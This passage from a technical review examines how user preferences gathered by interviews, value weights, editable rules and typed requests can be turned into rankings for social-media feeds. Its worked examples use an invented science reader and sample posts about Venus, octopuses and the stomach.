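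The test used simulated users and four kinds of problem. Each problem had 15 possible preferences, such as humour or worked examples, and each user cared about only two to four of them. On the scale below, 0 is the quality of an answer written with no knowledge of the user, and 100 is the quality of one written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
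|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by trial and error | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Bayesian questioning | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bayesian questioning did best in every comparison, but assuming that every user is average (third row) came within 4 to 6 points of it without asking any questions. Choosing questions adaptively made even less difference. After five questions, adaptive choice had closed 24% of the remaining gap and random choice 21%, which saved each user about one question. Nearly all of the lead over the prompted model therefore comes from the earlier profiles, which the prompted model never saw. That model was also Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the first row is weak evidence about today's prompted interviewers.

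Adapting questions to the user's answers isn't enough by itself. On mathematics problems, one of the other language models in the study changed its next question more often than the Bayesian system (44% of the time against 39%) but scored only 26.4. It switched between general topics, such as the user's background and how they liked to learn, and seldom reached the preferences that mattered.

### Borrowing a prior from a language model

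A new feed service has no earlier profiles to learn from. Arcanjo and colleagues tested whether a language model's general knowledge could replace them. Asking a model for preference weights directly doesn't work well, because the weights have no natural units. Their method asks for trade-offs that people can talk about:

1. The model reads a description of the choice and, if available, of the user, such as a commuter in her forties choosing between trains and a car.
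2. It estimates, for example, how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour.
3. The system converts the estimates to weights. If a franc has a weight of −1 and she would pay 30 francs an hour, a minute of travel has a weight of −30/60, or −0.5.
4. It uses these weights as the centre of the prior, with the same fairly wide spread around each one.
5. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

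When no price is involved, the model rates each feature's desirability from −100 to 100. A feed would need this version, but only one of the seven tests used it.

Those tests used records of real people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users per dataset. Before seeing any of a user's choices, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero. On three of the datasets, though, that lead disappeared after one observed choice. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the method's prior was as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. A platform that can interview 50 users would probably do better to learn from them instead.

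Personal details added little, and on four of the seven datasets accuracy was higher without them. The language model seems to predict what people in general want from a beer or a train journey much better than what a woman of a given age and income wants. A feed interviewer should probably use the model's prior for the average science reader and leave out the invented reader's age.

The method doesn't choose questions, but one of its findings suggests that overconfidence could mislead systems that do. When the researchers asked the language model for a plausible range around each estimate, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned at a reasonable speed. Information gain and the value of information both depend on how uncertain the system is. In the chess example, a system that was 99% sure about depth when it should have been 80% sure would calculate the question's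 value as 0.01 instead of 0.2. It would probably stop asking, and one reader in five would then get the wrong feed.

### What a list of features cannot express

Calculation has advantages over a prompt. The system can show users the weights it has inferred, and someone can check the number it used to choose a question. There is also fairly consistent evidence that a system makes better use of answers with Bayes' rule than with a language model alone. OPEN's personas predicted better than GPT-4 from the same answers. When Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model predict a user's next choice directly from earlier ones, it was up to 18 points less accurate than their method and never significantly better. But they used a 32-billion-parameter model with its reasoning switched off, and GPT-4 is older still, so today's strongest models may have narrowed the gap.

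The drawback is that users can express preferences only about features on the list. In OPEN, GPT-4 writes the ten features before the user says anything, so they are unlikely to include something as specific as dogs being sick. One complaint about the prompted interviewer in OPEN's study was that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", but a fixed list also sets the agenda, and nothing the user types can change it.

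Adding up separate weights also rules out some ordinary tastes. Suppose someone likes jokes about sport but wants medical posts to be serious. The weight for joking would have to be higher than the weight for seriousness in sport posts and lower in medical posts, so no single pair of weights can fit, however many questions the system asks. Adding a feature for "jokes about sport" would solve the problem, but ten features can combine in 45 pairs, and somebody has to work out which pair matters.

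A prompted interviewer handles both cases because the user can say so. Handa and colleagues suggest adding features to the list during the conversation when the existing ones explain the answers poorly. A feed interviewer could go further by having a language model propose several questions, with the likely answers to each and their probabilities. The system would then rank the available posts under each answer and ask the question expected to bring the largest improvement near the top of the feed. It would never ask about chess when there were no chess posts, but it could still ask about jokes in medicine.

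None of these studies tested such a system. Its weak point would be the probabilities, given how overconfident the stated ranges were. But a platform could check the probabilities against its own records. If users gave the answers rated 90% likely only 60% of the time, the system could correct its estimates before using them to determine when to stop asking questions.

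## From interview answers to a specification that can rank posts

When an interview ends, the system has a conversation and a set of importance ratings, but it needs a score for every post. Popowski and colleagues use a language model first to turn the conversation into a written specification, and then to filter and score posts using that specification. Something the user said can be lost at either stage.

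### The graded specification

The model writes the specification by filling in a template. It starts with a short statement of the feed's theme and purpose, then describes the kinds of post that deserve each range of scores:

| Score | Posts that belong there |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | The best types of post |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Those that meet the essential requirements but miss some other preferences |
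| 0.3 to 0.5 | Those that miss an essential requirement but still have some value |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Those with something good about them and nothing the user excluded |
| 0 | Those with anything the user excluded, or with nothing good about them |

A separate list covers faults that should lower a post's score without removing it from the feed. The model also has to follow the three levels of importance and describe posts that people really write on Bluesky.

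In the pilot study, the model instead summarised each conversation in two or three paragraphs of prose. A summary can record that someone wants calm, well-sourced news, but the ranking model must then judge how good a calm post without a source is. The bands settle some of these cases in advance, in words the user can read and correct. Most people would find it easier to check "facts and a link, but little background" than a numerical weight.

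The template puts a score of 0.5 in two bands, so a post that misses an essential requirement can tie with one that meets them all. It also doesn't set the size of the penalties, so a post that fits the top band but has one listed fault could reasonably get 0.8 or 0.4.

### A news feed before and after

One participant's own description was 29 words long. It asked for "unbiased news" and for reliable, well-sourced stories that would not turn out to be fake. The specification from the interview has about 400 words. It limits the feed to news about the United States, plus foreign events that clearly affect the country, and gives examples for each band:

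- **Top band:** an update on politics or the courts that gives verified facts in two to four sentences, adds some background and links to a reputable source.
- **Second band:** facts and a link, but little background.
- **Third band:** an accurate summary that names its source without linking to it.
- **Lowest band:** a calm, headline-like note with no link or context.
- **Excluded:** debunked claims, rumours presented as fact, and opinion with no reporting.
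- **Penalised:** alarmist wording, words in capitals, missing links and long runs of statistics.

Much of this spells out what "reliable" and "well-sourced" mean for a single post. The ranking model could not have inferred the focus on the United States. Oddly, partisan takes appear only among the penalties, even though unbiased news was the first thing the participant asked for. A partisan post with solid facts and a good link could therefore still make the feed. The participant may have wanted that, or the model may have put partisanship in the wrong list.

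The format may also improve the ranking by itself. The prompts that Popowski and colleagues published include no step for turning a user's own description into bands, so those descriptions apparently went to the ranking model as written. Part of the interview's advantage could therefore come from the scoring guide rather than the questions. A third feed, for which a model expands the original 29 words into bands without asking the participant anything, would separate the two effects.

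### Filter first, then score

The ranking follows a common practice in search engines, which decide what is relevant before they decide what is best:

1. A model reads the specification and writes a brief paragraph listing broad topics that could be relevant, including neighbouring ones.
2. The relevance filter compares posts with that paragraph, ten at a time. A post gets 1 if it fits, 0.5 if it partly fits and leans towards relevance, 0.4 if it leans away, and 0 otherwise.
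3. For each post that passes, a model with the full specification gives a quality score from 0 to 1, to one decimal place.
4. The system sorts the posts by quality score alone, ignoring likes, authors and dates.

Popowski and colleagues describe the filter's result as binary, so the cut-off is presumably between 0.4 and 0.5. A model that sees ten posts at once might compare them. To discourage this, the researchers wrote the filter's prompt like a computer program, with steps for clearing the model's memory and hiding all but one post. A language model can't literally carry out these steps, but its scores agreed closely with those it gave when it saw each post alone, and a plainer prompt did significantly worse.

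A quality score with one decimal place has only 11 possible values, so ties are common. If 35 posts score 0.9, something other than the specification determines which 20 the user sees. A prompt in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 1,000 and allows repeated scores only when two documents are equally relevant. That would break most ties, though a difference between 531 and 532 probably means very little.

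The researchers assessed relevance and quality in separate steps because a single prompt covering both had failed. The model treated an exclusion as one consideration among many, so posts on topics the user had ruled out could still score highly if they had other qualities the user wanted.

### Which step enforces an exclusion

According to the paper, the filter removes posts that are completely irrelevant or "specifically detrimental", and the quality score handles finer preferences. The published prompts don't quite do this, because they require the topic paragraph to stay at a high level, "WITHOUT qualifications or specifications", and to leave out anything about the type or framing of a post. For the invented science reader, the paragraph might list science, space, nature and technology, and might even add medicine as a neighbouring topic. It could not include "no human biology", because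 that is a qualification.

Her exclusion therefore depends on the quality score, where the model again receives it alongside everything she likes, which is close to the arrangement that failed. The specification now has an explicit line for posts to rate 0. That may be enough for a strong model, but Popowski and colleagues don't report how often excluded posts got through.

Adding exclusions to the topic paragraph would be risky, because a post that the filter wrongly removes never gets a quality score. A separate check between filtering and quality scoring would be safer. The model would receive only a post and the list of exclusions and determine whether any applied, so it would not weigh the post's good qualities against an exclusion. This would add only modest computation, because the check would run only on posts that had passed the filter.

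### Four posts for the invented reader

Suppose the invented reader's specification makes plain language essential and excludes human biology. She mildly prefers astronomy, fun facts and comparisons, and animals are welcome. Applying the template by hand to four invented posts might give these scores:

| Post | Filter | Quality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to go round the Sun | 1 | 0.9 | A plain, surprising fact about astronomy |
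| An octopus has three hearts, and one stops beating when it swims | 1 | 0.7 | Plain and surprising, but not astronomy |
| New preprint constrains the carbon-to-oxygen ratio of an exoplanet atmosphere | 1 | 0.3 | Astronomy, but not in plain language |
| Your stomach keeps replacing its lining so that it doesn't digest itself | 1 | 0 | Human biology |

The filter would give a post about train delays 0 and remove it. The stomach post is the hardest for the system to handle. It is clearly about science, and it is as plain and surprising as the post about Venus. A model that weighed its merits against its subject could easily give it 0.7, and the system would then show it to her while she was reading in bed.

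### When minor preferences outvote an essential one

The simplest way to combine preferences is a weighted sum, like the one used to calculate which question to ask. A post's score is the total weight of the preferences it meets. Suppose a reader has one essential preference, plain language, with a weight of 3, and five mild preferences with a weight of 1 each: astronomy, fun facts, comparisons, short posts and no emojis. A post that meets only the five mild preferences scores 5, and a post that meets only the essential one scores 3. A short fact about neutron stars written in jargon would therefore rank above a long, plain explanation of why bread rises.

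*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, because a text can make up for missing a critical requirement by meeting easier ones. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Not All Criteria Matter*. When all the criteria for grading an AI's answer have equal weight, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They also point out that overlapping criteria reward the same quality more than once. A specification that listed "calm", "gentle" and "not alarming" separately would count one wish three times.

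The problem gets worse as an interview adds preferences. The essential preference carries 75% of the total weight with one mild preference, 37.5% with five and 20% with twelve. The feed system uses a language model's judgement instead of a sum, but some participants' complaints fit the same pattern. One participant who asked for *Star Wars* posts found more of them in the feed made from their own description than in the interview's feed, which had some posts that seemed unrelated. Popowski and colleagues think that too few *Star Wars* posts were available and that the added preferences diluted the main one. A short description avoids this dilution because it contains few other preferences that could outweigh the main request.

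Better weights help only up to a point. Yang and colleagues asked a language model which criterion in each pair mattered more and calculated weights from its answers. On six benchmarks for judging which of two AI answers is better, these weights did better than equal weights and weights a model had assigned directly. But each comparison records only which criterion matters more, and a fixed ratio determines by how much. If that ratio is 3, the reader's essential preference gets three times the weight of each mild one, and the post with the jargon still ranks higher. To guarantee that the mild preferences can't outweigh the essential one, its weight has to exceed all of theirs combined, so it has to rise with every mild preference the interview adds.

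The system can avoid this by sorting posts by how many essential preferences they meet and using the mild ones only to break ties. The explanation about bread then ranks higher however many mild preferences there are. The drawback is that one wrong judgement about an essential preference can badly distort the ranking. If the model misclassifies an otherwise perfect post as too technical because of the single word "spectroscopy", the post drops below every plain one. The rule also does little for users who call everything essential.

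The bands are a compromise, because a post that misses an essential requirement can still score up to 0.5. This limit is only an instruction, which the model may not follow. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can skip checks or enforce limits inconsistently when they apply such rules themselves. In the paper's system, a model judges each criterion separately, and a fixed program then combines the judgements, applying any caps and vetoes in a set order.

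On four sets of AI-written texts, this program exactly matched the reference score more often than a weighted sum of the same judgements did, by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points. The weighted sum did better on some other measures. For example, it came within one point of the reference score more often on two of the four sets. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria fixed and found that neither weighting them nor grouping them in a hierarchy consistently improved accuracy, which suggests that the wording of the criteria matters more.

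None of these experiments involved feeds. For the invented reader, human biology and plain language should probably be fixed rules, with the milder preferences added together. The model must also judge those two requirements reliably, so the specification needs to describe what counts as "plain language".

### Variety and balance

Even perfect scores for individual posts can produce a poor feed. The post about Venus deserves 0.9, and so does another post that states the same fact in different words. Most readers would want only one, but scoring each post separately ignores what else is in the feed. Some participants in the feed study complained about this, and one called the interview's feed "extremely repetitive".

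Scoring posts separately has practical advantages. According to X's published notes, its model scores each post without seeing the other candidates, so that the score doesn't depend on which posts are in the batch and the system can store it. A later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. This reduces repetition when one astronomer posts ten times a day, but not when ten people post the same fact about Venus.

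A more general remedy is to build the feed one post at a time and mark down candidates that resemble those already in it. The usual method is maximal marginal relevance, which *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) applies to search results. Adapted to a feed, it chooses the post with the highest value of

λ × quality − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar post already chosen

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to variety. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tried 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 when searching for documents. If the first post in the reader's feed is the one about Venus, two of these settings choose different posts for second place:

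| Candidate | Quality | Similarity to first post | Value at λ = 0.75 | Value at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Venus post | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Octopus post | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The interviewer already asks whether users prefer breadth or particular subtopics, and the system could use the answer to set λ. But it should remove excluded posts before applying λ. At λ = 0.5, an exact copy of the Venus post would get −0.05, while the stomach post would get 0 if it resembled nothing already chosen. The reader would then see the one subject she had ruled out, because it differed from the posts already chosen.

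*Factual Yet One-Sided* points out that documents on the same side of a dispute can use different arguments and wording, so a penalty for similarity doesn't guarantee a mixture of sides. Guaranteeing one requires a separate limit on how many documents come from each side. In the feed pilot, a sports fan wanted mostly highlights and scores but said that posts about achievements "could be scattered throughout". A score for each post can move achievements up or down the feed but can't space them out. The system could instead sort highlights and achievements separately, then put the best remaining achievement in every fifth place.

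A language model can also reorder a whole list according to written instructions. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using lists of 30 videos that YouTube had recommended, mostly in sessions with a lot of political content. In one prompt, they asked the model only for a good match with the user's viewing history. In a second, they also asked it to favour a wider range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

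With all three models tested, the second prompt made conspiratorial and extreme videos substantially less prominent. Its rankings were less relevant to the user than those from the first prompt, but more relevant than YouTube's own order. Such instructions could express the sports fan's wish directly. But nobody can directly see how much relevance the model gives up for variety, because there may be no definite formula behind the order, as *Beyond Relevance* (2026) notes of a similar method.

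### Cost and delay

Popowski and colleagues used GPT-5 for every step. For each feed, the filter read 10,000 posts in batches of ten, which took 1,000 requests to the model. If fewer than 100 posts seemed relevant, it read another 10,000. The process took less than five minutes, which is acceptable for setting up a feed but much too slow for refreshing one on a phone. A service could score new posts continuously in the background, but this would be very expensive. Filtering 10,000 new posts a day for each of a million users with one feed apiece would take a billion requests a day. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lists cost, delay and safety among the reasons that platforms had not widely adopted recommenders based on language models.

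*Bonsai*, a tool for building Bluesky feeds from written requests, has users choose sources such as accounts, lists, hashtags and existing feeds. A language model then scores the posts from those sources. This should reduce the number of posts to score, but the feed will miss good posts from sources the user didn't think to include.

Most of the delay in the feed study came from the filter, and the researchers suggest replacing it with vector retrieval. A model converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each post is converted once, and the result is used for every user. The system then converts the user's topic paragraph too and finds the nearest posts, which takes far less computing than having a language model read them all. If retrieval supplied the 500 nearest posts, the language model would only have to score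 those. The search could also cover many more than 20,000 posts, which would help users whose specifications are too strict for a small inventory.

Embeddings are poor at exclusions, however. A search for "science but not human biology" may well return human biology because the request contains those words. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) tested how search models handle negation and found that only two kinds did reasonably well. Both read the request and the document together, so a service using them can't convert each post once and reuse the result. *E-SENS* (2026) instead splits a request into what the user wants and what they want to avoid, scores documents against each part, and penalises those that match the second. This adds some computing and depends on splitting the request correctly, but the feed interview's specification already lists exclusions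 separately, so much of the splitting is done. If a service keeps retrieval to broad topics, as the published filter prompt does, it can leave exclusions to a later check.

For the quality score, Popowski and colleagues suggest having a large model score a sample of posts and training smaller models to imitate it. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) applies this approach to search, training on a language model's judgements so that the large model doesn't have to rank results for every request. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) reports that training on such judgements improved Apple's App Store search in live tests. It helped most with rare searches, for which there was little user behaviour to learn from. A newly specified feed also lacks this data because nobody has used it yet.

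An app store can train one ranking model for everyone, but each feed has its own specification. Training a separate small model for the invented reader would mean using the large model to score perhaps a few thousand posts, then rescoring some of them whenever she changed her mind. A single small model that took any specification as input would avoid retraining, but it would have to apply 400 words of bands, exclusions and penalties nearly as well as the large model.

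## Fitting stated preferences into rules, weights and existing recommenders

Ranking by a 400-word specification takes a lot of computation and is hard to check, because a language model has to interpret the whole text for every post. Other systems first turn the user's wishes into something simpler, such as weights or rules. In most of these systems, users chose the settings themselves, but an interview could produce the same settings.

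| Form | What the user supplies | How the system scores a post | What the user can inspect | What the user cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value weights | A weight for each value, such as caring or tradition | Adds up weight × how strongly the post expresses each value | The weights | Subjects, and wishes that apply only in some contexts |
| Rules | Filters and weights for words, topics and authors | Removes posts that fail the filters, then adds the weights to a score for freshness | Every rule and its effect on a post | Genre, tone and the mix of the whole feed |
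| Editable plan | A description, then changes to the suggested sources and instructions | A language model rates relevance, and a formula combines it with recency and popularity | Sources, instructions and priorities | Anything the system has no data on, such as where an author lives |

### Weighting values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked posts by the values they express. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, achievement, tradition and tolerance. GPT-4o labels how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is

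Score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

Suppose the invented science reader gives "connection to nature" a weight of 1 and "novelty" a weight of 0.5. With plausible labels, three invented posts would score as follows:

| Post | Nature | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appeal to save a dying coral reef | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| An octopus has three hearts | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Your stomach keeps replacing its lining | 0 | 4 | 2 |

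The appeal comes first because Schwartz's value is about preserving the natural environment, and an appeal expresses that more strongly than a fun fact does. The appeal might well make her tense at bedtime. She also cannot exclude human biology, because it is a subject and not a value.

The labels also don't distinguish posts that contradict a value from posts that have nothing to do with it, since both get 0. A cruel joke and a bread recipe would both get 0 for caring. Raising the weight on caring would lift kind posts above both, but it could not push the joke below the recipe.

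The researchers tested whether people could recognise the resulting feeds. In the first study, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. The system then took about 270 posts from each person's feed on X and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order and said which feed reflected the value more. They were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others, the lowest of the 19 values.

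In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. Moving still more sliders did not lower the rate much further. People who combine values therefore often cannot tell their own feed from X's, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong weight.

People can also recognise a feed without liking it, and neither study tested which feed people preferred. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the order of the value-ranked feeds and X's order, and concluded that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a random order would also be uncorrelated with X's.

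Nineteen values may be too few. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected 145 values from six existing frameworks, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities value. They removed those that a single post cannot show, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. The remaining 78 include cheerfulness, usefulness and accuracy, which are closer to what people say about posts than Schwartz's values are. A browser extension labels posts on X as 0, 1 or 2 for each value the user has chosen, then reorders the feed with the same kind of weighted sum. The process takes five to ten seconds.

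In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library to a single framework. But all 12 tried the single framework first, so practice may partly explain their preference.

A larger experiment gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one framework each. Those with the library set weights for an average of about 38 of its 78 values. They also gave some broad values much less weight. The average for equality was 0.07, compared with 0.50 among people who had only the framework it came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice used more specific values instead, such as tolerance and compassion. They may instead never have got to equality, because they had ten minutes to consider the whole library.

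In 84 responses, people with a short list named something they had looked for and not found. The full library covered 55 of these, which is the better evidence for a long list. It had nothing for some of the others, such as wealth or queerness.

An interviewer could ask users about a few posts and set the weights itself, so users wouldn't have to adjust sliders. But a weighted sum still couldn't represent preferences that depend on the subject. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to see caring and societal security only in political posts.

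### Rules that a person can read

Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, built a tool for Bluesky in which a language model helps to write rules but never ranks posts. In its later version, a request goes through these steps:

1. The user types something like "more astronomy, no football".
2. The model proposes up to eight rules. It turns "no" into a filter that excludes posts, "only" into a filter that includes them, and "more" or "less" into a weight between −3 and +3.
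3. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, and can edit or pause it later.
4. The system removes posts that match any exclusion filter. If there are inclusion filters, it keeps only posts that match at least one.
5. It sorts the remaining posts by priority.

The formula for priority is

Priority = W − g × ln(2 + age in hours)

where W is the sum of the weights a post matches and g sets how quickly posts lose priority as they age. The user can choose a g of 2.8 ("Fresh first"), 1.8 ("Balanced") or 0.5 ("Timeless").

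Suppose the invented reader gives astronomy a weight of +2. The feed has an astronomy post from yesterday and an hour-old post that matches none of her rules:

| Setting | Astronomy post, 24 hours old | Other post, 1 hour old | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | −3.86 | −1.98 | Other post |
| Timeless | 0.37 | −0.55 | Astronomy post |

The arithmetic is easy to check, but few people could predict from "+2" which post would win. Even +3, the most the model may propose, would not be enough under the balanced setting.

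The same posts, rules and settings always produce the same order, and the tool can show which rules affected a post. The order still depends on a language model's judgement, because the model first gives each post up to five topic tags, which the rules then match against. A topic has to match a tag more closely to exclude a post than to include one, because users can see a post that a rule wrongly let in but not one that it wrongly hid. The drawback is that the invented reader's ban on human biology is more likely to miss a post about the stomach, tagged perhaps as "digestion".

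She also couldn't require plain language, because the tags describe what a post is about and not how it is written. Even if a tag for plain language existed, inclusion filters for "science" and "plain language" would let through any post that matched either one.

Seven people tried an early version, without the language model, in sessions of about an hour. They used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree, although nothing in the design prompted this. One liked filters because their effect is "binary". Another avoided filters for fear of missing something and used weights almost exclusively. People usually added an exclusion just after seeing a post they disliked. For example, one participant came across posts about generative AI and excluded "AI" and "GPT". This fits the idea that people struggle to predict what they won't want.

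The distinction these seven people made between firm exclusions and mild preferences resembles the importance ratings in Popowski and colleagues' interview. An interviewer could turn the exclusions into filters and the mild preferences into weights, then show the user both lists. Seven people are too few to show that most users think this way, but users could at least correct the lists easily.

Goyal and colleagues then had ten people compare three versions. The simplest had only buttons on each post to request more or fewer like it. The second added keyword and author filters, typed requests and a visible list of rules. The third added topic matching, weights, explanations and a history of changes.

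The buttons recorded a judgement but not the reason for it. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Someone who asked for academic papers got a keyword rule for "academic", a word that few posts about papers contain.

Clickable topic labels inside posts helped the most. With these labels, one participant who saw a post about both Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for more of one topic and less of the other. A feed interviewer could similarly show a post and ask which part the user likes.

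Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls, mainly because mistakes were harder to fix. Eight trusted the simplest version to interpret them correctly, six trusted the second and nine trusted the third. The second version showed people their rules but not how those rules had changed the feed.

Participants were split on weights. One complained that numeric weights left "the burden on my calibration", while another missed them when they were removed, because they found pressing a plus button easier than thinking of the right word. An interviewer could help both by asking which of two posts should come first and inferring the weight from the answer.

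The order in which participants used the versions may have affected these comparisons more than the features did, since seven of the ten preferred whichever of the two fuller versions they had used first. The researchers studied what people could express and repair, and did not measure whether the feeds were good.

Six participants wanted more variety, balance or novelty but had no direct way to ask for it. One wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their preferences. Rules, value weights and quality scores all apply to single posts, so they cannot reserve a tenth of the feed for surprises.

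### A plan the user can edit

Bonsai, the Bluesky tool that scores posts from chosen sources, keeps a language model in the ranking but lets users edit the instructions it follows. El Malki and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

1. **Planning.** GPT-4o reads the user's description and suggests sources and short instructions. The user marks each instruction as strongly preferred, preferred, shown less often or never shown.
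2. **Sourcing.** The system collects recent posts from the sources and checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. **Curating.** GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 for relevance. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, posts to show less often get 1 or 2, and the system removes posts that get 0.
4. **Ranking.** The system combines relevance, recency and popularity. Popularity is likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies, and the user chooses how much each of the three matters.

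The scores resemble the bands in the feed interview's graded specification. The main difference is the last stage, a weighted Borda count, which sorts the posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, gives each post points for its position in each list, and adds up the points using the user's weights.

Suppose three posts are ranked on relevance, freshness and popularity, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Relevance counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each. A fact about octopuses comes first on relevance and last on the others, so it gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 2. A post about a new telescope comes second on relevance and first on the others, so it gets 2.5 and wins. It would win whether its relevance score was 9 or 1, as long as it still ranked second, because only positions count. A fresh, popular post that the user had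 asked to see less often could therefore rank first.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, built 36 feeds and used the tool for a median of 11 days. Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with what the users had asked for. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% to be posts the system should have excluded. The 7% figure roughly indicates how often exclusions fail when one model call weighs everything at once. The rate may be higher in feeds that had exclusions, because fewer than half of the 36 included instructions to filter or reduce something. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o.

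The participants' experiences varied widely:

- Four put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile. One spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts and said this "sharpened the feed dramatically".
- Five were satisfied early and saw little point in further editing.
- Six were disappointed with their first feed, and either gave up or built a different one.

One of the disappointed users had asked for local people and for new accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on either, but it suggested sources anyway. An interviewer given information about what the ranking can handle could immediately tell the user that it can't meet these requests, which would save them from judging a feed that could not work.

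Some participants found their wishes awkward to write down. One struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this because other people had to live through it. The specification will miss any wishes that users hold back, even those they could have stated clearly. Users might find it easier to answer a private question about how they want to feel than to fill in a box labelled "never show".

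Most participants could connect posts to their instructions, but they often couldn't tell which source a post came from, so they didn't know whether to change an instruction or drop a source.

Several participants enjoyed being able to like or repost something without teaching the feed to show more of it. But one participant, though happy with the filtering, was frustrated that the feed didn't learn from behaviour, and wanted "to be more in control" while continuing "to be lazy". Commercial platforms offer something closer to that combination.

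### Requests to a commercial feed

Platforms already have an objective, and mostly let users adjust it. Meta's *User Control*, a statement updated in March 2026, says the company wants people to be in charge of the types of content they see. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes one such control, a panel for Instagram's short videos where people add or remove interests and look at sample videos for each. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can post a request that begins "Dear Algo". According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, the request expires after three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's examples were seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet.

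Google's Discover, a feed of articles, began taking text instructions in August. Facebook launched typed requests in October, which Bell (2026) reported in *Don't Like Your Facebook Feed?* with the caveat "Within reason, of course."

Requests like these can be as underspecified as any other description. Someone who types "less politics" may or may not want to hide news about the local council's plan to close a swimming pool. An interviewer would ask, but a system that only takes requests has to guess, and the user may never notice what it hid.

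Trattner's point that Facebook mixes requests with its existing signals matters because a mixture can leave a request with little effect. In a simple version, the platform would rank by

(1 − λ) × predicted engagement + λ × fit with the request

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented reader has asked for gentle astronomy and no human biology. The post about Venus has a predicted engagement of 0.3 and a fit of 0.9, while the stomach post has 0.8 and 0. The stomach post ranks first unless λ is above about 0.36. Meta's actual formula may be quite different, but any blend of this kind can let strong behavioural signals override an explicit request. Applying her exclusion as a filter before the blend would prevent that.

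Engagement can also be mixed in before any request takes effect. Alexandria and the value sliders reorder only posts that X has already selected, largely for their predicted engagement, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues saw no need to add engagement to their score. But if X selected no posts about octopuses, changing the weights could not add any. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Compass as a possible middle ground. Compass similarly leaves large-scale personalisation to the platform and lets users layer adjustments on top.

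El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", meaning controls that seem to give users power but change little. A platform could address that worry by publishing how much requests change feeds. For example, it could report the share of posts about a subject in the week before and the week after users asked not to see it.

### Keeping a feed working

Bluesky lets anyone build and publish a feed, so its feed creators have years of experience with what happens after a preference becomes a rule. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 of these creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds.

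Most of the 24 creators interviewed relied on keywords, and 21 used someone else's tool. Some had written a working text-matching pattern that they didn't fully understand and avoided changing. Being able to inspect a rule is of limited use to someone who can't read it. A language model that explained each rule in a sentence and showed a few posts the rule would remove might help more than another setting.

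Rules also stop working as other people's behaviour changes. Spammers attach the most popular hashtags to posts selling products, so one creator excluded posts that combined those hashtags with typical spam words. Other creators switched from keywords to lists of approved accounts, which exclude newcomers as well as spam. Interviewing the user can't reveal these changes in advance, because other people cause them.

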